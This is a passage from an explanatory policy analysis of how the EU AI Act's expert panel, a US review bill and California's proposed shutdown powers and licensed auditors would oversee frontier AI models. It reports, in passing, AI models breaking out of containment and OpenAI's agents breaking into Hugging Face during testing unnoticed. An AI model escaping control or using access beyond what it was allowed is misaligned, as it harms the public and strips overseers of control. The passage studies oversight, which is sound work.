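Under this bill the NSA's recommendations would be more than advice, because a developer would generally have to carry them out before releasing a model. But if the review was late, the developer could still release the model. The extension makes a late review less likely than under OpenAI's plan, as long as the NSA has enough staff to use the extra time. Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would instead let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

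### Sixty experts and a qualified alert

The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives its expert panel a more formal role. Article 68 creates the panel, and a 2025 implementing regulation sets out how it works. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who led the work on AI Assurance Levels.

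Members serve renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission. They must be independent of AI developers and publish their interests. When it advertised the posts, the European Commission (2025) said a membership could end if, for example, the member lost that independence, stopped contributing effectively or, in the Commission's opinion, breached confidentiality. These rules protect members much better than short contracts protect the UN Ombudsperson, although the body receiving the advice still chooses the advisers.

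The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", under Article 90. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole EU
- a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations

An alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and identify a contact at the company. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that a simple majority of the panel can adopt an alert (31 votes if all 60 members take part). Neither the company nor any government has a vote.

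To write a good alert, the panel may need information that only the developer has. If a third of its members approve (20 if the panel is full), it can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. The AI Office, which the panel advises, can refuse the request.

### If the Commission does nothing with an alert

Under Article 90, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after an alert. It must first inform the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, and the AI Office must tell the Board about any measures that follow. The article doesn't require the Commission to investigate or to explain publicly why it hasn't. The European Commission's *Recital 163* refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital explains a law's purpose and can't by itself require an investigation.

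If the Commission acts, it can demand documents and test the model. Experts from the panel may carry out the tests. Article 93, as adopted in 2024, also allows the Commission to "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The company would have more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Act adopts a rule from EU product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts, except in urgent cases. The company can also go to the EU courts, where Yassin Kadi won his case.

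The people exposed to a dangerous model are in a weaker position. If 40 of the 60 experts vote for an alert about a model that helps users design a pathogen and the Commission takes no action, the model stays on the market, and the panel cannot remove it by voting again. The panel publishes its opinions and recommendations without the confidential parts, and it could embarrass the Commission by publishing alerts the same way. The panel would be harder to ignore if the Commission had a duty, like the US transport secretary's, to answer each alert in writing.

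The Commission has some reasons to hesitate. Most of the leading developers are American, and its investigations of US technology companies have already angered Washington. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who negotiated the Act, considers far too few, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

### No alert so far

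The Commission's full enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. It had planned to rely on the panel's alerts for the year before that, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But applications for the panel stayed open until mid-September 2025, and the Commission didn't appoint anyone until June 2026, so nobody could issue alerts for about ten of those twelve months. The UN's new Focal Point has the same problem, because nobody has been appointed to the post yet.

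The panel appears not to have issued an alert by 25 November 2026, when the European Commission described its work in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, then contributed questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

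This may currently be more useful than an alert. The AI Office can now open an inquiry without one, so an alert matters mainly when the experts see a danger that the office has missed or does not want to address. The panel had also met in person only once by late November, so it had limited time to build a case.

Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed. Four EU lawmakers say the current rules don't apply to research, testing and development, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects its internal market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the powers extend. If the lawmakers are right, the panel could identify a similar danger during testing, but the Commission would have little authority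 to stop it.

The EU also depends on access that the US government can cut off. After the US export controls in June, it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The panel's right to ask for information is less useful if the US government forbids the company to give access to the model.

### What California's experts proposed

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom brought together four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, to suggest changes to California's AI safety laws. The state's Government Operations Agency developed the resulting November report and consulted the four along with the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). News reports often attribute the report's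 recommendations to the four experts instead.

One proposal would let state officials shut down a model immediately, but only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. Jefferson Public Radio describes this power as a response to companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system themselves. Developers would also have to show in advance that they can switch their models off.

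Officials would learn of problems mainly from the companies and their auditors. The report recommends shortening the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline would help, but companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, as was the case with OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in.

The auditors, which California calls independent verification organisations, would turn state standards into tests and assess models throughout training, development and use. The state would license them and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, though the public might still see only a redacted version, as with METR's report on Anthropic.

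The report also asks California to consider assigning auditors itself, so that they no longer need to please the companies they review. Auditors would then depend more on the state, since officials would assign their work and could revoke their licences. Publishing the criteria for both decisions and allowing auditors to appeal against losing a licence would reduce the risk that they write what officials want to read.

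### Who would review a shutdown order

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an emergency shutdown order would take effect immediately, before a court reviewed it, and that the developer could ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

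Anthropic had none of these assurances in June, when a rule requiring the least restrictive measure might have kept Mythos 5 available. A judge could end the shutdown against the government's wishes, which no advisory body in this field can do.

The review's value depends on how well a judge can assess the evidence within a few days. The state would claim that many people might die, and the developer would claim that it was losing business and that the test was mistaken. Most judges would probably leave the order in place unless the state's evidence was plainly weak. They could decide better if an expert who had no part in the order had repeated the test. California could assign a second auditor to do this, since the auditor whose findings led to the shutdown could hardly be neutral about them. The second auditor would only advise the judge, who could act on the advice.

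The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order, draw lessons and update the state's safety guidance. This would help with the next emergency, but it isn't the same as judging whether the last order was justified. If the office had helped decide on the shutdown, it would be reviewing its own work. A fixed expiry date, as the Atlantic Council proposes for federal orders, would put more pressure on officials than a duty to lift the order when the danger has passed.

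None of this is law, and California has no such shutdown power. The four experts advised an agency, and the agency's report is only advice to the legislature. Lawmakers can ignore the recommendations without giving a reason, and can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Earlier advice has slowly had some effect. In June 2025 another expert panel concluded that the industry needed outside evaluation, and by autumn 2026 Newsom had signed one law creating a framework for the verification organisations and another creating a register of AI auditors.

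Congress could still override whatever California passes. OpenAI's plan would replace state laws on frontier safety with a single federal law, and Khan warns that this could remove working state rules years before CAISI is able to carry out its role. California's power to order a shutdown might then be replaced by a federal evaluation that can't stop a release, even when it is finished on time.
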